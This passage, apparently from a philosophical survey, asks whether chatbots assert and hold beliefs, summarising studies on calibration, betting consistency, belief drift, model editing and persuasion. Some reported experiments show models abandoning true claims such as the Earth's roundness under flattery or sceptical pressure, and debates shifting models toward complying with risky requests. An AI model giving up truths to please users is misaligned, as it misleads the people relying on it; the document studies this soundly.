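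In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) adopt Brandom's argument that asserting is an action and therefore requires moral agency. They think that machines are not moral agents and cannot be responsible for their outputs, and that this limits when those outputs can serve as reasons for belief.

In a second case, the assistant tells the woman that the bridge opened in 1889. She replies that the plaque on it gives 1887, and the assistant apologises and withdraws its claim. The next day, in a new conversation, it tells her again that the bridge opened in 1889. This happens because, as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, each conversation with a chatbot is insulated from the others, and the underlying model does not learn from its users in real time.

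During the first conversation, the assistant did much of what Brandom asks of a speaker. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* objects that such systems only conform to regularities in how people talk, without responding to the norms behind them. If the speaker is a thread, the next day's repetition does not prove this, because the second thread never withdrew anything and so broke no commitment. But the woman can then hold the first thread to what it conceded only by going back to the old conversation.

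According to *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025), a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement because they are trained only to continue text. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement. The case of the plaque makes this second failure plausible. The woman's complaint affected only the rest of that conversation. She could also have clicked a button to report a bad answer, and the company might use her report to train a later model. But that would be an odd sanction, since it would fall on a model that had never spoken to her.

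Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious considerations both for and against the claim that chatbots assert. They propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how the ability to assert develops. This fits the case of the plaque fairly well. A small child may agree that the moon is not following her home, then insist the next evening that it is. We correct her without accusing her of going back on her word. But a child learns from being corrected and eventually becomes someone we can hold to what she says. The woman's corrections don't change the assistant's weights, so it remains a proto-assertor however often she corrects it.

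### Letting the company speak, or pretending

Perhaps the company is making the assertion. Butlin and Viebahn discuss how people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, much as a minister makes statements through a press officer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* lists Butlin and Viebahn, along with Green and Michel, among the philosophers who hold a chatbot's owners responsible for its speech.

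If the company asserted everything its assistant wrote, it would have told the woman that the bridge was closed while telling her husband that it was open. It would also have withdrawn the date of 1889 and asserted it again a day later. Nobody at the company held these opinions or knew about the conversations. A press officer can speak for a minister because the minister has approved the message or authorized her to decide it, but no one at the company has decided anything about the bridge.

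More plausibly, the company answers for the statement without having made it, as an owner answers for a dog that bites. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that moving responsibility to the owner leaves a gap, because the commitments and entitlements in speech hold between the speakers. The woman can demand compensation from the company, but if she asks how it knows the bridge opened in 1889, nobody there is likely to have a reason to give her.

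Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that chatbots make any assertions to answer for. On this view, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful", because users treat them as props in a game of make-believe. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience imagines a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text can prompt us to imagine that someone is telling us things, even if the chatbot has no intentions.

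Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that readers pretend, but Mallory also explains how we can learn from the pretence. Italy is not a boot, but someone told that Crotone is on the arch of the boot learns where the town is. Similarly, we "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and believe the "answer" because the marks on its screen reliably match the results of correct arithmetic. How far to trust a chatbot likewise depends on its design and training data.

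On Mallory's view, the assistant that withdrew the date is a character in a game, so it breaks no promise by repeating the date the next day. Similarly, Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another, but this does not make Watson a liar. The woman can still learn from the repetition that the model tends to produce the date 1889 and that correcting it has had no lasting effect.

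This account explains well how people can learn from chatbots without being deluded about them. It explains less well why the woman who turned her car round for no reason feels entitled to an apology. A fictionalist will say she should complain to the company, as she could to the manufacturer of a faulty calculator. The view also depends on the premise that chatbots lack what meaningful speech requires. Mallory restricts it to the systems that existed at the time and allows that later ones might have intentions. If Keeling and Street are right that characters can really have beliefs, at least part of the users' supposed pretence is true.

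### What a memory could add

Suppose the company gives the assistant a memory, and after the first conversation the assistant records that the plaque gives 1887 and that it has withdrawn its claim of 1889. If it reads this entry before answering the next day, it can give the right date and cite the plaque. A record can therefore keep a commitment in force after the conversation ends, as Otto's notebook keeps an address for him.

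The commitment then belongs to the larger system, because the model that writes the reply may have had no part in forming the belief. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024) describes an agent made of a Talker and a Reasoner. The Reasoner forms beliefs and stores them in memory, and the Talker reads the latest ones before it replies. If asked why it believes something, the Talker could only give a reason the Reasoner had stored or make one up.

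A memory that covers only the woman's conversations would not stop the assistant from telling her husband that the bridge opened in 1889. A memory shared by all users could prevent this. In the opening case, it would contain both the council's notice and the colleague's report, so the assistant could give husband and wife the same answer. But any user could then plant a false date for everyone else, so the company would need rules about which sources can change the record.

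*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that stored memories can make a chatbot seem more continuous than it is. In its example, a system says "Yesterday changed me" and claims to be more afraid of losing itself now. External software may have supplied the memory of yesterday, and the process that produced yesterday's words may have ended. The paper distinguishes the persistence of an apparent individual from the persistence of a subject, meaning a single process that has to live through the consequences of the character's actions.

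A believer need not live through the consequences of its beliefs. An entry in the assistant's memory can do much of what a belief does, whether or not anything lives through the consequences. The requirement is more convincing as a condition for being answerable for a statement. A memory can help the assistant keep its word, but nothing happens to the assistant if it fails to.

The company can lose money and customers. It decides what the memory keeps, and could delete the entry about the plaque or replace the model at any time. If the woman misses a hospital appointment because the assistant was wrong about the bridge, a well-kept memory would let the assistant tell her which report it had relied on. Only the company could compensate her or make sure that the next driver got a better answer.

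## Whether a model's reports and choices fit one set of beliefs

Suppose the driver's assistant gives a 60% probability that the Mill Road bridge is closed. The driver offers it a bet that wins two points if the bridge is closed and loses one if it is open. At that probability, the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the assistant should accept.

If the assistant refuses the bet, it may have no settled opinion about the bridge, and its report and refusal may be unconnected pieces of text. But people also turn down good bets because they dislike losing, which doesn't show they were insincere about the odds. The assistant may also have misunderstood the terms. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single refusal.

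Someone who thinks belief is a pattern in behaviour needs reports and choices to fit together, because a belief that predicted only what the assistant said about probabilities would explain very little. A representationalist needs one internal state to inform both what the assistant says and what it does about the bridge. If one state produced the report and an unrelated one produced the refusal, neither would function as a belief. Both views allow some mismatch, since people's reports and choices often conflict too, and both allow the assistant to be consistently wrong about the bridge.

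### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number could account for everything a model said and chose about a case. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of the three kinds used in their branching experiment. In the first kind, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease; in the second, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf was a werewolf; and in the third, whether the first of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

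Each model answered sixteen prompts about every case. The table gives the versions for a patient.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 | Give the probability of disease as a number, choose a range, or choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
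| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient |

The examples in the last three rows are the same problem in different words. A bet that wins *r* points or loses one gains points on average when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is one third when *r* is 2. Smolin and Wilder also used values of 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

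They called the hidden number *z* and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For every prompt with two options, they assumed that

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β·logit(z)

where a = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as accepting the bet, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. In words, the stronger the belief, the likelier the action, and on the scale of log odds the relationship is a straight line. Each prompt has its own α and β. A large β means that the choice depends sharply on the belief, and α and β together fix the point at which the model is as likely to act as not. Here are two hypothetical models that both reach that point when *z* is one third.

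| Degree of belief, z | Chance of accepting if β = 4 | Chance of accepting if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 75% |

The restriction to such a simple formula matters because a single number with enough digits could encode all sixteen answers for anyone with the key, and nobody would call that number a belief. Wilder makes the general point in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything, so its behaviour has to be predictable in the particular way a belief would make it.

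Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three reports to predict the thirteen decisions, then from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases with different answers to the same prompt that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5.

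The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their choices shifted in the right direction as *z* rose, but weakly and erratically, whereas the most capable models came close to switching at a threshold. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers instead of one, and more flexible curves instead of the straight line, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

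The comparison may overstate how well the weaker models did, because Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which a model gave an unreadable answer to any of the sixteen prompts. This removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases and none of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

They then tested whether the formula could predict choices in settings it had not been fitted on. They fitted it on two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicted choices in the third. They also fitted it on two subjects, patients and werewolves, and predicted choices in social science. Finally, they changed the framing and the subject together. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones, so an observer would have to study a weaker model afresh in each new setting.

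In the branching experiment, answers varied with the model's own reasoning even when the evidence was identical. This counts against the possibility that *z* measures the evidence and has little to do with the model's opinion of it. That possibility arises because all sixteen prompts about an elderly patient with diabetes contain the same worrying facts, which could push every answer in the same direction.

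### What one report is worth

Using sixteen prompts to measure one opinion is laborious, so Smolin and Wilder checked how well the numerical probability alone predicted the other answers. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that they got from using all the other answers. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary.

A report can be informative even if the model's choices do not match it literally. Suppose an assistant accepts the two-for-one bet only when *z* is above 0.7. If it reports 60%, it will refuse the bet, and anyone who knows its threshold can predict the refusal. Many of the weaker models behaved roughly like this, needing a higher *z* to take a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about thresholds or costs. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, because risk aversion would have the same effect. They suggest that such models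 have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. Framing had little effect on the strongest models.

This treatment of refusals is lenient, because almost any steady habit will look coherent if an observer may choose a separate threshold for every kind of prompt. The predictions across framings are better evidence because the instruction fixed the expected threshold and all the framings had to share one α and one β.

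### Betting against a stated probability

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their actions, and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion.

The first test used a fair coin. The model had $100 to bet in a market that put the chance of heads at 25%, and it was told to maximise its expected winnings. Heads was underpriced, so the ideal bet was all $100 on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the ideal amount in every version of the task, and only Gemma 2 ever backed the wrong side.

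Pal and colleagues then used real forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence, gave it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model picked the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models picked the other side more than half the time. When the models had to maximise the logarithm of their money, which rewards smaller bets, most placed bets that were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been.

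The market price gave the models information they did not have when they stated their confidence, but this cannot easily explain why they changed sides. If the assistant thinks a closure is 70% likely and the market price implies 50%, deferring partly to the market might lower its estimate to 60%. It should then bet less, but still on the closure.

Some of the reversals might come from a simpler mistake, betting on whichever outcome the model thinks is more likely, regardless of the price. Suppose a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market prices it at 80%. The model should bet *against* the event because it is overpriced, but a model making this mistake would bet on it. The fair-coin test could not detect this, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. A coin that landed heads 60% of the time, in a market that priced heads at 80%, would have been a better check.

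The sides that a model bet on under the two goals had a correlation of around 90%, so the bets were not random. They reflected some stable tendency, but a different one from whatever produced the model's stated confidence.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model would search more often when its confidence was low. Most models did so only moderately, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure, there was no relationship between confidence and searching. Pal and colleagues also had a user tell the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in.

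A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen, and still not act consistently with those probabilities. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated but sometimes acted less consistently than far smaller models.

### Information that the report leaves out

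In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed two conditions for a test that would not depend on a model's preferences, since nobody knows how much weight a model gives to losing a point.

First, the report should contain everything the model knows that bears on the decision. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients, then diagnoses forty of them with it. If those forty turn out to have the disease more often than the other sixty, the model's choices drew on information missing from its reports. Yamin and colleagues say that such an agent must "know more than they say".

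A machine that reported random numbers and chose at random would pass this test, because its choices would carry no information about any patient's heart. So they also required that, as the model's reported probability of disease rises, its choices shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

Across four medical tasks, they found that the models' reports were imperfect summaries of what their decisions revealed, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. An earlier version of the paper gives figures for GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Every model failed the strict form of the first test on every task, but the margins varied widely. On heart disease, knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of GPT-5's choices by 16.4% when the model reasoned minimally and by 4.2% when it reasoned at length. With long reasoning, GPT-5 passed the second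 test on all four tasks. The other models' failures mostly involved the option of making no diagnosis.

These results are closer to Smolin and Wilder's than to Pal and colleagues', and Wilder worked on both. But the disagreement with Pal and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the studies used different measures. Pal and colleagues counted a bet as wrong if it was on the wrong side of a price. Smolin and Wilder's main test measured only whether an observer could predict the model's choice, so a model that consistently refused good bets could do well on it and badly on Pal and colleagues' test. The two studies also have no models in common, and Pal and colleagues' models are all older than the GPT-5.6 models that did best in Smolin and Wilder's study. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the measure would require running both tests on the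 same models.

### Probabilities that do not add up

A model's reports can also conflict with one another. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure such inconsistencies among models' probabilistic beliefs. They conclude that models do not consistently match an ideal Bayesian, whose credences obey the rules of probability and change with evidence as Bayes's rule requires.

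Yamin and colleagues' earlier version includes a simple example of such a rule. Suppose half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40% chance of disease and non-smokers 20%. It should then give a patient whose smoking status is not given a chance of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%. The models' estimates usually missed such targets by much more than an ordinary statistical program's did. The models whose choices best fitted their reports did not reliably have the most consistent reports.

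So Chen and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A nurse might be hopeless at combining percentages and still send the right patients for tests, because her choices follow her sense of how ill each patient is. We would say she had opinions about her patients but was bad at arithmetic. A model could also produce a flawless set of probabilities and ignore them when it acted.

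It also matters whether the reports come from one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules such as extensionality, which requires the same event to have the same probability however we describe it. Within a single dialogue, stronger models were mostly coherent. We should expect this if each instance has its own degrees of belief, but the model may also just be making each new figure fit the earlier ones in its context window. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones, so some of these lapses may become rarer.

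*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests a subtler rule, called the martingale property. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view, its probabilities may vary but should not move in a predictable direction, because its own answers give it no new information about the question.

Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 0.6. If its first answer is B, the probability of B on the next round rises to 0.7, and if its first answer is something else, it falls to 0.45. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, so the probability does not drift on average. If the 0.45 were 0.6 instead, the average would be 0.66, and an observer could predict that the model's own answers would, on average, raise its probability of B.

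In the experiments, models drifted in this way over the early answers and then settled on a coherent distribution. Putting some answers in the prompt at the start made them settle sooner. Training the models against drift also reduced it, and neither method reduced accuracy.

The settled distribution may not be what the model believed all along, because a model that has a long list of its own answers in front of it may just be continuing the list. The martingale property is also necessary but not sufficient for reasoning as a Bayesian would, since a program that always assigned 0.6 to B, whatever anyone told it, would have the property too. A researcher could test whether the settled figure is the better measure of belief by checking whether it predicts the model's bets better than the first figure does.

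### Whether the numbers measure credences

All these studies need a way to measure a model's confidence as a number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that anyone has a reliable way to do this. They defend three claims.

They first claim that when researchers say a model is 75% confident, they generally mean it literally. Many researchers want to train honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This distinction only makes sense if they think the model has some confidence to report.

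Keeling and Street's second claim is that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated building from text alone, but the model's grasp of statistical patterns in language might also explain it. Probes can detect something about truth in a model's activations, but Keeling and Street point out that the detected state need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions, a probe could detect those instead.

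The third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may not track them. One method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the number in any single reply depends partly on random sampling. A noisy measure can still be useful, though, and Keeling and Street allow that many replies together might be informative.

Another way to measure a model's credence is to ask it "Is the bridge closed?" a hundred times and count how often it says "yes". The count depends on temperature, a setting the user controls. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 it will answer "yes" about 69% of the time, and near zero it will almost always do so. The model's opinion has presumably not changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, but they still see no positive reason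 to expect the count to match a credence. It doesn't match in people, since a driver who is 70% sure that the bridge is closed will say "yes" every time we ask.

A researcher can also skip the sampling and read the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes". She can add the probabilities of synonyms such as "sure", but if "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of confidence. Rewording the question could also change the figures.

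Keeling and Street wanted a reason to think that models' reports carry information about credences. Smolin and Wilder's results partly provide one, because the best models' reported probabilities predict a wide range of their choices, as credences should. If the reports only imitated a confident person, it would be a strange coincidence for the choices to match them.

The results only partly answer the question. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a psychologically real state that helps cause behaviour, whereas *z* is a number that an observer infers from behaviour. An interpretationist will think a credence needs to be nothing more than this, but anyone else will want to know what in the model corresponds to *z*. Smolin and Wilder also took the scale of *z* from the reports, setting it so that the average reported probability would equal *z*. If a model systematically overstated its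 confidence, their method would attribute the discrepancy to its choices.

### Beyond yes-or-no questions

A hospital's risk calculator could pass most of these tests. It computes one probability from a patient's record, prints it, and compares it with whatever threshold a doctor enters. Its reports and recommendations would be fully consistent because they all come from that probability, yet few people would say it believes the patient is ill.

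The strong models in Smolin and Wilder's study did more than that, since they read game transcripts and descriptions of experiments and followed instructions in ordinary English. But the score measures only how well one number accounts for choices about one unknown with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They want to see whether such predictions succeed in tasks with more than one decision.

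Most beliefs also affect how other questions should be answered. A model could report 60%, take the two-for-one bet, choose the ring road at every sensible threshold, and still tell the next passenger that the number 4 bus is running over the bridge as usual. None of the sixteen prompts would reveal this inconsistency, because they all concern the same unknown.

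## Whether beliefs last under pressure and change for good reasons

Suppose the assistant says the Mill Road bridge is closed, and the driver replies, "No, it's open," without giving a reason. If the assistant believes what it said, it should stand by its answer, perhaps after asking how she knows. If she then sends a photograph taken a minute ago of traffic crossing the bridge, it should change its mind.

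Neither reaction means much without the other.

| | The driver just insists | The driver sends the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn assistant | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Flattering assistant | Changes its answer | Changes its answer |
| Assistant that responds to reasons | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |

A researcher has to try both insistence and evidence to tell the three assistants apart, because the first and third respond the same way to insistence, and the second and third respond the same way to evidence. The driver's word is also some evidence, since she may be looking at the bridge, but saying it five times is no more evidence than saying it once.

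### Arguing a model out of a round Earth

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressured models to change their beliefs without giving them evidence. They chose five propositions that a model should not give up in conversation: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the Apollo Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They define a core belief as one that many others depend on, so a person who gave it up would have to revise many other beliefs. The belief about Madrid is the least central of the five.

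Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the model rejected. The researchers could then choose from twenty challenges to try to change its answer. Some appealed to friendship or trust, and some argued that the model had only its training data and no way to check it. Others used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised its style of arguing. None offered evidence about the claim itself. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it merely admitted some uncertainty.

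All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave in to appeals to friendship, typically within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model said that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk, "just between us". In February 2026, Sokol and colleagues tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to arguments about knowledge. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then conceded that they could not rule out any particular claim, and finally withdrew the proposition.

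Sokol and colleagues held five conversations for each model and proposition and counted the model as capitulating if it gave in once, so their results show that models can fail in this way but not how often they do. The results also don't distinguish endorsing a falsehood from suspending judgement. A philosophy student who cannot refute the sceptic may suspend judgement about the shape of the Earth and still set her watch correctly when she lands in Sydney. GPT-4o went further than suspending judgement when, after agreeing that the Earth is flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. But it may only have been working out what would follow if the Earth were flat. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they asked for sincere acceptance in their prompts.

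The models defended the proposition until they had no rebuttal left, then gave it up. A purely sycophantic model would have agreed at once, so they were responding to argument to some extent. But an argument that applies equally to every proposition is no reason to give up this one in particular. A person can say, "I can't answer you, but two and two are still four." No model said anything like this when it gave in. Sokol and colleagues predict that people would respond this way more often, but they did not test any people. They also did not test less central propositions, so we don't know whether the models give up central ones less readily.

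### A choice that nobody wrote down

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a version of twenty questions. A model received a list of ten numbers or ten named things, secretly chose one and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen. The original game then continued without that question. The table gives the percentage of turns on which the reported choice changed.

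| Model | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.36 | 22.64 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.37 | 11.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.46 | 37.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.00 | 12.25 |

Most of the models changed their choice at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues set the temperature of these models to zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Letting a model reason first had mixed effects. On numbers, it raised DeepSeek's rate to 54.25% and lowered Claude's to 71.15%.

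Another player might not notice the changes. If a model switches from a polar bear to a panda, "yes" is still the right answer to "Is it a bear?" GPT-4o's answers never contradicted one another in these games, even though its choice kept changing.

Perhaps the models never made a choice, and each time computed again which item would fit the conversation so far. A person who picks the panda can remember picking it, but the conversation contains no record of the model's choice. The activations stored for earlier words could hold a record of it, as they can hold a plan to end a line with "rabbit", but here they apparently did not do so reliably. The problem went away when the context stated the choice.

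The result is evidence against these models having lasting beliefs about their own unspoken choices. It has little bearing on whether they believe that Paris is the capital of France, since they learned that in training and do not have to carry it from turn to turn. Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its choice. The rate of change fell from 36.83% to 13.99%, but its answers still contradicted one another in every game. Writing the choice in a file would be easier and more reliable than training the model to keep it.

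### Long conversations and long books

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after having them talk or read. They also tested the models' behaviour with tasks in which the choice of tool implied a view. For instance, a model that favours veganism might book a vegan restaurant.

In the debates, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to comply with a risky request. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure and answered questions about policies such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's view or conduct changed.

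| Model | View, after debate | Conduct, after debate | View, after reading | Conduct, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

When another model tried to persuade it with facts, GPT-5 changed its view 72.7% of the time. In tests of GPT-5 and Claude, the models' stated views changed in the first few rounds, while their behavior kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Reading a text generally moved the models' stated views towards its politics. Models that did their own research changed their views less, perhaps because they kept short summaries rather than whole books.

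These figures show that the models are easy to influence, but not that they change for bad reasons. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to score against, and someone who changes her mind after ten rounds of argument may have heard a good argument. A decision to comply with a risky request is also not obviously a belief. The gap between the columns is more troubling, because Claude's conduct changed much more often after debates than its stated views did. Asking for its opinion would therefore have been a poor way to predict what it would do.

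Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to what a book said about a topic or to its general outlook. Across three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases after reading the full text, in 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest to each topic, and in 76.7% when it read only the ten closest sentences. They conclude that the broader framing mattered more than the relevant information, but either one alone seems to have produced nearly the full effect.

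### Changing no more than the evidence requires

Formal puzzles do have correct answers. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems and scores them against the AGM postulates and further conditions for several revisions in a row.

All seven models did well on Success and Consistency. A model that learned Ada was not in France would accept this and stop saying she was in Paris. But the models systematically broke Inclusion, which forbids adding anything that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new information. A model might break it by concluding that Ada had gone to Spain. The models also broke Preservation, which protects unrelated beliefs, such as Ada's having a nut allergy.

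After several revisions, the models often kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

A high score on Success is weak evidence of belief, because a model that agrees with whatever it is told would also score highly. Preservation is a better test, since a model cannot pass it just by agreeing. But even a perfect score would not settle whether a model holds beliefs, because Doyle's truth maintenance system could keep track of Ada's allergy through a hundred revisions, and few people would say it believed she was allergic.

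### Irrational or merely inaccurate

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues call something *arational* if the norms of rationality do not apply to it, and *irrational* if they apply and it fails to meet them. A toaster is arational, so it isn't irrational even when it burns the bread. Being inaccurate is different from both. An assistant that believes a bridge is closed, because it has not heard that the bridge reopened this morning, is inaccurate but may be perfectly rational. If it believes both that the bridge is open and that it is closed, it is irrational whether or not the bridge is open.

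They argue that a base model is arational. Its task is to predict text from the internet, which is full of contradictions, so a model that contradicts itself may be predicting that text well. If a false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the model would perform better with the false one. Since truth is not the standard for its internal states, none of them are beliefs.

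Later training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the model's internal states can then acquire the function of being true. The norm of coherence then applies, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Training on text chosen for its truth or connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect.

To extend the argument to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in *p* from its reply to "Is it the case that *p*?":

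credence in p = A / (A + D)

Here A is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and D is the total probability of all the ways of saying no. If A is 0.45, D is 0.15, and the other 0.4 is the probability of evasive replies, the credence is 0.75. The definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would not work for a model that lies.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is closed and 0.5 that it is not. The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth by adding up the squared errors, so a lower score is better. The table compares this model with one whose credences add up to 1.

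| Credences in "closed" and "not closed" | Score if the bridge is closed | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not the bridge is closed. The philosopher James Joyce proved that every set of credences that breaks the rules of probability has a rival that is closer to the truth in every case. Anything that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, even before it learns the facts.

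It is still hard to show that a particular model is irrational. A model that contradicts itself may have failed to be coherent, or it may have accurately learned contradictory text, and nobody can check all of a large model's training data for contradictions. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models trained on human ratings commonly tend to agree with users, probably because the raters preferred agreement. A model that gives up the claim that the Earth is round to please a friend may be doing what part of its training rewarded. If its training also gave it the aim of truth, it has failed by that standard, but its designers gave it two conflicting aims.

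*Are language models rational?* is more cautious about change over time. It argues that norms such as Bayes's rule do not yet apply to language models, because nothing clearly counts as evidence for them and because training changes a model from outside, not through its own response to reasons. This is hard to accept for current agents, since a coding agent that runs a test and reads that it failed has something very like evidence. If the agent still assumed after that that the month came first in the dates, it would be fair to call it irrational.

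### Editing a belief from outside

Engineers often want to correct one fact in a model's weights without retraining it from scratch. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues asked what else should change after such a correction. If a model learns that a viper is a vertebrate, it should also accept the paraphrase "vipers are vertebrates" and the implication that a viper has a brain. Its answers about whether vipers are venomous, or whether Chile is a country, should stay the same.

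Hase and colleagues used models with about 100 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the larger models in recent experiments. Before any editing, the models gave consistent answers to rewordings of a question less than 70% of the time. The researchers could correct single facts fairly well, but they did much worse when making several corrections in a row, until they trained an editor specifically for this. They also mapped which answers changed when they altered others, and found many connections that made no sense. They concluded that the models had the qualities of believers only to a limited extent.

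Three years later, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubted that such tests were well defined. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it outputs the claim that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American or both Canadian, and the edit doesn't settle which. Or suppose the new claim is that the Space Needle is in London. A person who heard this would want to know who said so, and whether someone had moved the tower or built a copy. The edit gives no source or reason, so it is unclear what a rational believer would conclude about the Seattle skyline.

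It is also unclear whose belief the engineer is editing. If a model expresses the beliefs of many characters, she could change what one of them says without changing the others.

To get a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on artificial sentences based on a database of facts, and calculated what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the same sentences. After they edited the model, its probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian ones. This shows that the editing methods did not produce coherent beliefs, but not how the model would have responded if given a reason.

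### Implanted facts

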